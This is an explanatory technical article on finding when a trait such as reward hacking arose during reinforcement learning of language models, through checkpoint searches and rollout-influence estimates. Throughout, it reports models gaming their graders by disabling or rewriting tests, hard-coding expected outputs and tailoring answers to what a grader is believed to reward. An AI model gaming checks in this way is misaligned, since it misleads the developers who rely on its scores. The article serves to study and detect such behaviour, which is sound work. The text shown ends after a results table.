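# Finding when a trait appeared in reinforcement learning by evaluating saved checkpoints

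## How reinforcement learning forms a trait and what record it leaves

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers mostly use it on a model that can already write, to improve its mathematics, programming or conversation. The model can also pick up a trait that nobody intended. The best-known is reward hacking, where the model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

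Some unintended traits are merely odd. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but took months to find the cause, and GPT-5.5 had already started training by then.

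A developer in that position has to go back through the training run. One way that takes few resources is to test copies of the model saved throughout the run, find the stretch in which the trait appeared, and read what the model was writing and what was earning reward at that time. How much this reveals depends on how training builds a trait and on what the developer kept.

### The training loop

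A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The current model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer, or sequence of actions, is a rollout.
3. A grader scores every rollout. The grader may be a set of test cases, a rule that checks the final result, or another language model.
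4. The program compares each score with the scores of the other rollouts for the same prompt. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. The program shifts the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Then the loop starts again with the changed model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. To save time, the program generated 8,192 answers at once and spread them over sixteen steps. An update could therefore use answers from a copy of the model up to fifteen updates old, so even a complete record of this run would not link a behaviour to one exact step.

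The advantage formula is short:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's own score, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) cover all the answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes sixteen answers, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If one answer passes, the mean is 0.0625, the standard deviation is about 0.242, and the passing answer's advantage is 0.9375 / 0.242, or about 3.87. Other cases follow in the same way:

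| Passing answers out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Advantages of all passes, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

(These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Software that divides by one less than the group size gives 3.75 in the first row.)

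Suppose fifteen honest attempts at a hard programming task fail and one rollout passes by switching off the tests. That rollout gets the full advantage of 3.87. As the trick spreads, each instance gets a smaller advantage, but the combined push towards it keeps growing until half the group does it. When all sixteen do it, the push disappears, because a group with identical scores yields an advantage of zero. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of GRPO. The late rollouts, where the hack is everywhere and easy to spot, may therefore have taught the model almost nothing. Anyone tracing the trait needs to look further back for the rollouts that built it, which are mixed in with many honest failures.

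Basic GRPO also gives every token (a word or word fragment) in an answer the same advantage. An update therefore strengthens everything in a passing answer, including phrasing that did not help it pass.

### A model that writes its own training data

When a developer trains a model on a fixed collection of documents, the effect of one document is the difference between that model and one retrained without it. Retraining may take far too much compute, but the effect is well defined because every other document stays the same.

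*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular dependency in reinforcement learning, in which each piece of experience changes the model and the changed model then produces the next experience. Suppose a model switches off the tests in one answer per thousand. At 512 rollouts a step, that is roughly one such answer every two steps. Its effect on the model depends on how the other fifteen attempts at the same prompt turn out. Its advantage is 3.87 if they all fail, 1 if seven of them pass honestly, and zero if they all pass. If the advantage is positive, the next version of the model is slightly more likely to write such an answer again, so the next batch contains slightly more of them, and the cycle repeats. Removing that one rollout would change a single update directly and every later batch indirectly.

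Hu and colleagues warn that ignoring the indirect part would make the estimates deviate from the true effect, with errors that may compound exponentially from round to round. The indirect part also can't be calculated by the usual differentiation, because the model draws its answers at random and a random draw has no gradient.

The drift also affects performance. *DeepSeekMath* compares training on answers from the starting model with training on answers from the current model. The two methods do about equally well early in the run, because the two sets of answers are still much alike, but later the second method does clearly better. So a developer cannot use answers generated by the starting model as a stand-in for what the model was learning from thousands of steps later.

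When a trait appears may also depend partly on chance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems with known loopholes in the grading, and found that repeated runs of the same recipe reached widespread hacking at different steps. When they used five real runs of a recipe to predict the typical timing in five other runs of that recipe, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. The model's initial rate of hacking did not determine the timing either, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the point where hacking dominated.

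The loop can extend beyond a single run. OpenAI says developers reuse model-written answers as example answers for later training, and a search of the example data for GPT-5.5 found many entries containing "goblin" and "gremlin". A model that acquires a trait this way may already show it at the first checkpoint of its reinforcement learning, in which case that run's checkpoints can't be used to find when the trait appeared.

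### Checkpoints and logs

A run can leave two kinds of record, and neither is automatic.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at a given training step. Developers can choose what it contains, and verl, an open-source training framework, has a setting for this. The weights are enough to test the model, but resuming training faithfully also requires the optimizer's internal state, the running averages carried from one step to the next. A developer who saved only weights can examine an old version of the model but cannot properly replay the training that followed.

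Checkpoints are valuable because researchers can test them with prompts that nobody had thought of during the run. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took several checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 model and trained two copies of each, one on invented documents saying that the grader preferred a certain coding style and the other on invented documents saying the opposite. They then measured how far the two copies' behaviour diverged, which they could not have done from logs of the original run. Publishing checkpoints lets outsiders run such tests too, and Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, released theirs with their data.

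The other record is the log of rollouts and their scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists the four fields of a minimal entry as step, input, output and score. Deng and colleagues kept a much fuller log, with more than 19.3 million rollouts, their rewards, and the hacks a detector found in them.

Unlike checkpoints, logs show what earned reward. OpenAI's goblin investigation relied on this information. The company compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. It helped that OpenAI could examine that reward separately, because a log of only the total score might have hidden the preference among everything else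 the graders were measuring.

Without the log, a developer can load a checkpoint from the right period, have it answer the training prompts again, and score the new answers. These will be typical of the period, but they won't be the answers used in training, so a rare hack that occurred in a group of failures may not appear again. Keeping only a small sample of the rollouts is also inadequate, because the advantage depends on the whole group and can't be recomputed from, for example, two answers out of sixteen.

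Without checkpoints, a developer can still use the logged answers to count how often a behaviour occurs at each training step. But the count covers only the training prompts, and those often change during a run. If the hard tasks come late, a rise in test-skipping may be due to the harder tasks as much as to a change in the model. The log also doesn't show whether the trait appears in situations outside training.

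A rising score can mean better work or better exploitation of flaws in the scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that during training against a model that rated helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. Wang and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score used in training, from a clean reward that lacks the exploitable flaw. They could track both because they planted the flaw themselves, adding a bonus for features such as self-praise to an ordinary grader's score. Most real runs have no clean reward available. Wang and colleagues also point out that a single late answer can look fluent, with the shortcut becoming visible only when that answer is compared with ones from early in training, so whichever record the developer keeps has to span the run.

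### Behaviours and dispositions

"The model skips tests" describes a behaviour, while "the model pursues whatever it thinks the grader wants" describes a disposition. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, and researchers measure it by how often the behaviour occurs on a set of prompts. Evidence that a model skips tests is often not evidence that it has the broader disposition, though it is easy to infer one from the other.

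Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from what they call reward-seeking. A model can have a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests by adding "pytest.mark.skip", a line that tells Python's test software to skip a test. It can do this without ever reasoning about the reward. Reward-seeking is broader, because the model forms a belief about what the grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to fit. A model can do either without the other, and a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. In one of their examples, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model answers 4, which a search of the logs for skipped tests would not detect.

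Hacking can also stay fairly contained. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports on a model that learned hacks suited to particular contexts, and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, without becoming more broadly misaligned. ChatGPT's goblin mentions, by contrast, also increased outside the setting where they were rewarded. When OpenAI tracked the mentions over training, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy personality prompt, where that reward did not apply, as in samples with it. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which on its own could make the behaviour look confined to that setting.

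A behaviour and the disposition behind it can therefore appear at different times. The log may show when test-skipping became common on the training tasks, but the wider tendency, if there is one, can be detected only by testing the checkpoints on other prompts.

### When, and why

Prevalence is the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour at a given training step. Onset is the first step at which prevalence meets a stated threshold. Deng and colleagues set theirs at half of all rollouts; a lower threshold would give the same onset or an earlier one. The window is the stretch of training between the last checkpoint without the trait and the first with it.

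DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that knowing roughly when a trait appeared may not reveal its cause. DeepSeek-AI counted reflective words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" in the model's answers and found that their use rose gradually to between five and seven times the starting level. The word "wait", however, was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The company took this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages. But at step 8,200 it had also doubled the maximum length of an answer, and the answers became much longer. The higher limit may have led to the extra uses of "wait", though it can't have started the spikes if they began before step 8,200. The reported timing, after step 8,000, is too imprecise to tell which came first.

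Researchers differ on how to find when a trait appeared. Some would test the checkpoints first, since a modest number of evaluations can narrow the search to a window whose rollouts a developer can then examine. Others would estimate the influence of individual rollouts, meaning how the final model would differ if the run had left each one out, and use those estimates to find the source. Still others argue that many traits have no single onset, because prevalence climbs gradually from a level above zero and the date depends mostly on the chosen threshold.

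## The case for testing checkpoints first

Testing a checkpoint does not require gradients, the derivatives that many influence estimates rely on, and it works for any behaviour that someone can score, such as skipping tests or mentioning goblins. The search also produces rollouts that people can read and debate, whereas influence estimates assign each rollout a number.

Supporters of this approach claim that a few thousand test answers can cut the reading from about a million rollouts to some tens of thousands. They don't claim that the rollouts in the window caused the trait. They also don't claim to have found the one true moment when it appeared, since a different threshold or set of prompts could give a different window.

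Ordinary training curves are a poor substitute for testing checkpoints. OpenAI notes that the goblins appeared although no evaluation collapsed and no training metric spiked. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play the board game Diplomacy and compared a run that improved with one that stalled. The two reward curves looked alike until step 9, but the models' use of the command that ends a phase of the game had diverged at step 6. The researchers found this signal after they knew which run had stalled, so the result shows that a behavioural measure can move before the reward does, but not that anyone would have picked the right measure in advance.

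### Choosing what to count

Suppose a model has finished a run of 1,000 steps, with 1,024 rollouts per step, and now often switches off the tests it is supposed to pass. The developer saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, for a total of 41 including the starting model. Before evaluating any of the checkpoints, the developer has to decide what counts as switching off the tests.

Deng and colleagues faced a similar decision in an environment where the model could write its own test function for the grader to run. Their program labels each rollout as a hack, correct, or other. It treats a test function as harmful if it passes a placeholder solution that only returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or checks less than the real tests do. A rollout with a harmful test function counts as a hack even if the solution is correct, and even if the trick fails. Counting only successful hacks would give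 a lower prevalence and possibly a later onset.

Even a word search needs this kind of care. OpenAI eventually added "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" to its list of suspicious words, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

A measure can also be too broad. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned a model to imitate exploits in programming tasks and tested eight checkpoints. This was supervised training, not reinforcement learning, but counting a behaviour at a checkpoint works the same way. By the third checkpoint, the model was exploiting flaws in about 0.45% of its answers. Four kinds of exploit, generally the more complicated ones, first appeared at the fourth checkpoint or later. A single count of all exploits would have made these four seem to appear as early as the easier ones.

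Automatic labels contain mistakes too, and these matter most when the trait is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of clean answers. At a true prevalence of 1% it flags about 2.9% of answers, and two out of three flags are wrong. At a true prevalence of 20% it flags 20.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the developer has measured both error rates on hand-labelled answers, a short formula corrects the count:

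true prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The correction is unreliable when the flagged share is close to the false-alarm rate, so it makes sense to set the threshold well above that rate.

### Narrowing the search

The developer starts with five widely spaced checkpoints and collects 400 answers from each. With a threshold of 20% prevalence, the results put the onset between steps 500 and 750. The developer then tests a checkpoint near the middle of that range, keeps the part where prevalence crosses the threshold, and repeats until no untested checkpoints remain inside the range.

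| Step tested | Prevalence | Bracket after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 250, 500, 750, 1,000 | 0.5%, 1%, 4%, 38%, 71% | 500–750 |
| 625 | 14% | 625–750 |
| 700 | 26% | 625–700 |
| 650 | 17% | 650–700 |
| 675 | 22% | 650–675 |

This search takes nine tests and 3,600 answers, whereas testing all 41 checkpoints would take 16,400 answers. The bracket from step 500 to step 750 contains ten 25-step intervals, and repeated halving finds the one where the trait appeared in at most four tests. If the developer had saved twice as many checkpoints, the search would need at most one more test.

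The developer could have tested only the first and last checkpoints and then started halving, which would have taken at most eight tests. The coarse sweep adds one test in the worst case, but it gives the developer a rough picture of the whole curve, which matters a lot if the curve has more than one rise.

Wang and colleagues had language-model agents run a similar search on logged rollouts, without loading any saved checkpoints. The successful agents looked at steps from across the run, picked a suspicious pattern, measured how common it was at different steps, and then sampled densely around where it became more common. The researchers call this "bracket-and-shrink". One agent, which had no hint about the flaw in the grading, noticed that more and more answers ended with "feel free" phrases. It put the onset at step 91, which matched the reference date.

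Another agent in their examples looked mainly at the first and last steps. It correctly recognised that the model was hacking, but it put the onset at step 631, the end of the run, where the hack was obvious. The reference date was step 116. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate search behaviour, so they don't show how often each strategy succeeds. However, in a separate experiment, several predicted onsets also moved towards the end of the run when the researchers sharply limited how often an agent could inspect or analyse the data. More inspections improved the estimates overall, but not every increase brought them closer to the reference date.

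### How many answers each test needs

With 400 answers, the prevalence at a checkpoint is only an estimate. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the prevalence and n is the number of answers. At a prevalence of 20% and 400 answers, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin is about 4 points either way.

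Sampling error hardly affects the first halving test, because 14% at step 625 is more than three standard errors below the threshold. The last two tests are much less reliable. If the true prevalence at step 650 were exactly 20%, the developer would measure 17% or less about 7% of the time, and would then discard the wrong side of the bracket.

How far this moves the onset depends on how steeply the curve is rising:

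timing error ≈ error in prevalence / slope of the curve

Prevalence rises by 34 points between steps 500 and 750, or 0.136 points a step, so an error of 4 points in prevalence moves the estimated onset by about 29 steps. The uncertainty about where the onset falls is therefore larger than the 25-step window the search returned.

The remedy that takes the least work is to collect another 1,200 answers at each of steps 650 and 675. This would halve the margin to 2 points and the timing error to about 15 steps. The total would then be 6,000 answers, still far below 16,400. Alternatively, the developer can keep the current estimate and also read the neighbouring windows.

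The standard error formula assumes that answers are independent, but several answers to the same prompt are correlated because some prompts elicit the trait more than others. With n answers in total, m per prompt, and a correlation of c between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of answers is n / (1 + (m − 1)c). Four answers to each of 100 prompts, with a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to about 210 independent answers, which raises the standard error at a 20% rate from 2 percentage points to about 2.8. Collecting one answer to each of 400 prompts avoids this problem. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint also prevents a change of prompts from looking like a change in the model.

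Detecting a rare trait takes many more answers. If the true prevalence is p, the chance of seeing no case in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a developer who sees no case in 400 answers can rule out only a prevalence above roughly 0.75%. In the example, the starting model switches off tests 0.5% of the time. A test with 400 answers would find no case about 13% of the time, and the developer might then wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had created the trait.

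In EleutherAI's experiment, the share of answers containing exploits rose from 0.03% at the first tested checkpoint to 61% at the last. At 0.03%, a sample of 400 answers has only about an 11% chance of containing an exploit. The researchers therefore collected 64 answers per problem at the early checkpoints and three per problem later, when exploits were common. They also tried a shortcut called importance sampling. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that tended to lead to an exploit, counted the exploits that followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words unprompted.

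The shortcut's early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Their trend perfectly predicted which kinds of exploit would later exceed 10%, but EleutherAI acknowledges that this test mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. For dating a trait, collecting more answers seems safer than using the shortcut.

How precisely a developer can date the early growth of a trait depends as much on how steeply its prevalence rises as on the sample size. A developer may reasonably want this date, because each hacked answer gets its largest advantage while the hack is still rare. In the example, prevalence rises by only 3 points between steps 250 and 500. With 400 answers per checkpoint, sampling error would make the step at which prevalence reaches 2% uncertain by around 115 steps either way. Reducing this to the 29 steps of the later search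 would take roughly fifteen times as many answers.

### Finding a change without a threshold

The 20% threshold is a choice. Deng and colleagues use 50%, which would put the onset in the example run between steps 750 and 1,000. Change-point fitting doesn't require a threshold because it estimates where the series changes most.

The simplest version tries every cut that splits the series in two. For each cut, it replaces each side's values with that side's average and adds up the squared errors. With the five coarse results, a cut between steps 500 and 750 gives a total squared error of about 552, and the next best cut, between 750 and 1,000, gives about 988. The fit selects the same bracket as the 20% threshold. But it would also return a best cut for a series that rose in a straight line, so the developer still has to check that two flat levels fit the data better than a straight line does.

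Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, look for transitions without naming a trait first. For each candidate point, they compare the distribution of the model's outputs in the settings just before it with the distribution just after. One of their measures is 0 if an ideal classifier could not tell the two sets of outputs apart and 1 if it always could. They treat local peaks in this measure as transitions. When they applied the method to the training of Pythia, a family of openly released models, different prompts gave different transition times.

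This method could help a developer who suspects that something changed but doesn't know what. However, someone must choose how many checkpoints to compare on each side. The method also uses the model's probabilities for each next word, and many more samples. One demonstration, which varied a number in the prompt, used 10,280 short outputs for each value. A peak can also come from a change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising the temperature produced two transitions in one Pythia model whose weights were held fixed, so a developer must use the same temperature at every checkpoint. Somebody still has to read the outputs to find out what changed.

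### Curves that rise more than once

Halving works only if prevalence crosses the threshold once. When prevalence at the middle checkpoint is below 20%, the developer assumes the trait has not yet appeared and discards all earlier checkpoints. If the trait had already appeared and disappeared, the search misses its first appearance without any warning.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, document such a case. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their solutions. During roughly the first ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of rollouts. Most attempts failed because the new tests contained checks that the model's own solution could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly went back to attempting honest solutions. They then returned to rewriting the tests, but replaced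 the checks with print statements, which always pass. The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds.

Suppose a developer searches this run for the onset of attempted hacks. The starting model may already exceed the threshold, which would put the onset at step 0. If the first coarse test is at step 20 instead, the search finds the second rise and misses the first. Neither result comes from sampling error, so collecting more answers would not help.

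Counting attempted and successful hacks separately solves most of the problem here. Attempts fall and rise again, but successes are rare until the later strategy takes over, so a binary search can find when they became common. In other runs, the developer may not be able to split the trait this way. It then helps to run an automatic classifier on a sample of logged rollouts from every part of the run, look for all the rises, and search each one separately. This can still miss a temporary rise that falls between two coarse tests and doesn't appear in the sampled logs.

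### Reading the window

The search has narrowed the example run to the 25 steps between 650 and 675. At 1,024 rollouts a step, that is still 25,600 rollouts, more than anyone will read.

The developer should first run the classifier over the whole window, then check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged rollouts by hand. If the run generated sixteen rollouts per prompt, the window contains 1,600 groups. The most useful groups contain answers both with and without the trait, because the developer can directly compare their scores on the same prompt. OpenAI's goblin investigation relied on such comparisons.

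A successful test-skipping hack predictably scores better than a failed honest attempt, so the developer wants to know where this happened. Sorting the comparisons by prompt, environment and reward term may show, for example, that most of the reward for skipped tests came from one set of tasks whose grader counts a skipped test as passed.

Counting hacks alone can point to the wrong environment. Suppose environment A has 300 groups in which 15 of the 16 rollouts hack successfully and one fails, while environment B has 300 groups in which one rollout hacks successfully and 15 fail. A contains 4,500 hacks and B contains 300. But with a pass-or-fail grader, the advantages of the passing rollouts add up to 3.87 in every group, so the total is about 1,160 for each environment, even though B has one fifteenth as many hacks. A developer who read a random sample of flagged rollouts would see almost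 none from B.

Deng and colleagues found that in an environment where the model could see some of the tests, many rollouts passed those tests with wrong solutions. Clear cases of hard-coding, where the model writes the expected outputs directly into its code, were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated training.

The developer should also track the honest pass rate through the window, along with any changes to the task mix or the training settings, because a sudden supply of problems that the model can't solve may matter as much as the flaw in the grader. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, lower limits made successful hacking take over sooner. With easier problems, one of their two models kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking.

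Sampling and summarising make the reading manageable. Yan and colleagues sampled 900 of the 3,200 games in their successful run, taking six groups from each training step and six games from each group. A language model condensed each game from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed the summaries for each step. Another model used the results to propose how behaviour had changed.

Even a plausible description of the window needs checking. Yan and colleagues asked language-model judges which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a proposed pattern as a hint. Only three of the fourteen patterns from the summaries made the judges significantly more accurate, although experts had rated the summary patterns as helpful and easy to interpret. Of the 29 patterns from another method, 26 did. That method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's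 internal activity into features people can often name, and grouped related features together. The summaries were probably at a disadvantage because the excerpts were only 250 tokens long, while the summaries tended to describe strategies that unfold over a whole game.

A developer who filters the window for incriminating words in the reasoning could also easily discard the earliest examples. EleutherAI looked for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in the reasoning that preceded successful exploits. The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, but in only 16.7% of 192 at a later one. The early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. The classifier should therefore label answers by what they do.

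Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting an onset show an earlier period when the behaviour was absent or weak, the rise itself, and later rollouts in which the behaviour still earns reward. The last requirement suits reward hacking well, but a trait that spread from another behaviour may not meet it. The Diplomacy model of Yan and colleagues received 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. Someone investigating only the diary would find no reward for the repetition, because the explanation was in the messages. When the scores don't account for a trait, the developer should therefore look for similar behaviour that rose at the same time and did earn reward.

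## The case for estimating the influence of individual rollouts

A developer who finds the window knows when the model changed, but not which of the 25,600 rollouts in those 25 steps changed it, or whether the responsible rollouts are in the window at all. In the example run, prevalence had already reached 14% by step 625, so earlier rollouts may have caused much of the change. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's use of "wait", knowing when a trait appeared may not reveal its cause.

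Supporters of influence estimates would therefore ask instead how the final model would differ if the run had left out a particular rollout. Answering that would identify a cause directly, regardless of when the rollout occurred or what it looked like.

A rollout can reinforce a trait without showing it. Suppose one rollout in a group of sixteen passes by switching off the tests, and the other fifteen try honestly and fail. The advantages of those fifteen add up to −3.87, so the update that makes the hack more likely also makes honest attempts less likely. A classifier that looks for switched-off tests would flag the one hack and miss the other fifteen rollouts. An influence estimate could also, in principle, connect the Diplomacy model's duplicate diary entries to the duplicate messages that earned reward, without anyone having to guess the link.

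### What it means to leave a rollout out

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the effect of leaving out one training sample as

effect = f(final model without the sample) − f(final model)

The target function f takes the model and returns a number that measures whatever the developer cares about. If f measures how readily the model switches off tests, a negative effect means the model would switch them off less readily without that sample, so the sample contributed to the trait.

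"Without the sample" means that training returns to the update that used the sample, leaves the sample out of that update, and then continues to the end, with each later version of the model generating its own new rollouts. The definition therefore includes the indirect effects that make reinforcement learning hard to trace.

This definition is harder to apply to GRPO. Liu and colleagues study Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which the advantage depends on how the outcome compares with a second model's prediction of the expected reward. Dropping one sample from a PPO update doesn't change the others' advantages. In GRPO, each advantage depends on the scores of the whole group. If the developer drops the one successful hack but keeps the other advantages as they were, the fifteen honest failures still count as worse than average. If the developer recomputes the advantages,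 all fifteen have the same score and the model learns nothing from the group. Anyone applying the definition to GRPO has to choose between these two counterfactuals.

Researchers estimate a rollout's influence from gradients because measuring it by retraining the model is impractical. Testing a million rollouts this way would take at least a million retrainings. Even testing one would take many, because training runs differ by chance.

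### Scoring rollouts within one round

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which some quantity would change if that weight increased slightly. Hu and colleagues compute two gradients, one for the target function and one for the training objective on a single record. Their score is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

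score = ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, z)

θ stands for the model's weights, z for the record, and L for the objective that training is meant to increase. Suppose a model has only two weights, the target's gradient is (2, −1), and one rollout's gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on this rollout raises the target by about 0.008. A rollout with the gradient (−0.3, 0.4) scores −1.0 and lowers the target by about 0.01.

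The idea comes from TracIn, a 2020 method for models trained on fixed datasets. TracIn adds up such products over all the updates that used a sample. Hu and colleagues apply it within a single round of PPO, in which the program collects a batch of records and trains on them. The records don't change during the round, so the circular dependency between model and data doesn't arise. However, the score covers only the change over that round.

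They tested the method mainly on games and simulated control tasks, where a record is one action in one situation. In a driving simulation, they traced how the model learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the highest-scoring records came from almost any traffic situation. In these records, the model either slowed down and got a positive advantage or did something else and got a negative one. Later, the top records came from situations similar to the one being studied. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and mostly noise. The most influential records therefore changed during training, and scoring only the last round would have missed the earlier ones.

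Hu and colleagues also removed records that scored as harmful to the model's reward, then repeated that round of training from the same starting point. This mostly improved performance, while removing a similar number of random records mostly reduced it. When they filtered every round this way, a procedure they call iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), the model matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, depending on the task.

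However, adding the scores together doesn't predict the effect of removing many records at once. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, removing every record with a negative score saved 8.9% of the rounds on average, while removing only the worst eighth of those records saved 28.2%.

### Writing the target for a trait

In most of these experiments, the target measured how well the model earned reward. Someone investigating reward hacking can't use that target, because a successful hack earns reward, so it would score as helpful and a filter would keep it.

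Hu and colleagues' other target, the log-probability of one action in one situation, is a better starting point. *BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing their targets with any differentiable measure of behaviour, and adding up the scores over time to see when the behaviour emerged. For the model that switches off tests, a developer could use

f(θ) = average of [log π(hack | prompt) − log π(honest answer | prompt)]

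where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and the average covers a fixed set of prompts, each with one hacking answer and one honest answer. Subtracting the honest answer matters because some updates simply make the model better at writing code, which would raise the probability of both.

The hacking answers should come from the model's own rollouts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" more often when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Nautiyal compared the gradient of the nonsense word with two targets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.11 to 0.30 in three runs when the target was built from the places where the word occurred in the model's answers, but −0.11 to 0.002 when the target put the word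 at the start of an invented reply. A developer who writes an artificial example of a hack could therefore get scores that are useless or even have the wrong sign.

Log-probability can also rise without a measurable change in prevalence. If the probability of one exact answer rises from 1 in 10⁴⁰ to 1 in 10³⁹, its log-probability rises by 2.3, but nobody will ever see that answer in a sample. Before trusting any scores, the developer should check that the target rises and falls with measured prevalence across the saved checkpoints.

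### Following a rollout through later updates

An influence score that only measures effects up to the end of a round can have the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues found LunarLander samples that looked harmful over a short horizon but helped to steady the lander and benefited the model in the long run. Their three-step estimator, RL-IF, measures how removing a sample affects later rounds.

First, it calculates how far the weights would shift if the update gave the sample slightly less weight:

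Δ = (η / b) ∇ℓ(θ, z)

Here η is the learning rate, b is the number of samples in the update, and ℓ is the loss, which training tries to reduce. Second, it carries this shift through every later update:

new Δ = (I − (η / b)H) Δ + B Δ₀

Third, it takes the inner product of the last Δ with the gradient of the target at the final model. The result estimates how much the target would differ if the run had left out the sample.

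The two terms in the second step represent the two ways a rollout affects later training. The first term covers later optimisation, because a slightly different model would learn slightly different things even from the same later rollouts. I leaves the shift unchanged, and H contains the curvature of the loss, which determines how later gradients respond to the shift. The second term covers later sampling. Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the current round, when the model generated that round's rollouts, and B gives the effect of generating different rollouts. The second term is zero in the round that used the removed sample, because that round's rollouts already exist.

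A case with one weight and one update per round shows how much the second channel could matter. If (η / b)H is 0.2, later optimisation shrinks the shift by 20% each round, leaving 11% of it after ten rounds. Adding a B of 0.3 makes the shift grow by 10% each round instead, reaching 2.6 times its original size after ten. Reward hacking could plausibly grow this way, since it reinforces itself.

The random draw still has no gradient, so Liu and colleagues differentiate the probability of each draw instead. For every later rollout, they multiply the change in its probability by its contribution to the model's update. This yields an estimate of B from rollouts the run already produced.

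They also prove that ignoring the sampling channel adds a relative error that grows only slowly with the number of rounds. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the removal. With a constant learning rate, the same proof would give a bound that grows exponentially, which wouldn't rule out the compounding errors Hu and colleagues warned about.

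### Comparing the scores with retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates on Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking tasks, over two consecutive rounds of training. For each task, they chose 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples. They removed each subset, retrained the model without it 32 times with new rollouts in the second round, and averaged the change in the target. They used a rank correlation to check whether subsets with higher total scores had larger measured effects. This correlation is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

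A separate test on FrozenLake, where the model must cross a small grid without falling into holes, removed single samples and used an ordinary correlation.

| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 | — |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF, optimisation channel only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| RL-IF, both channels | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

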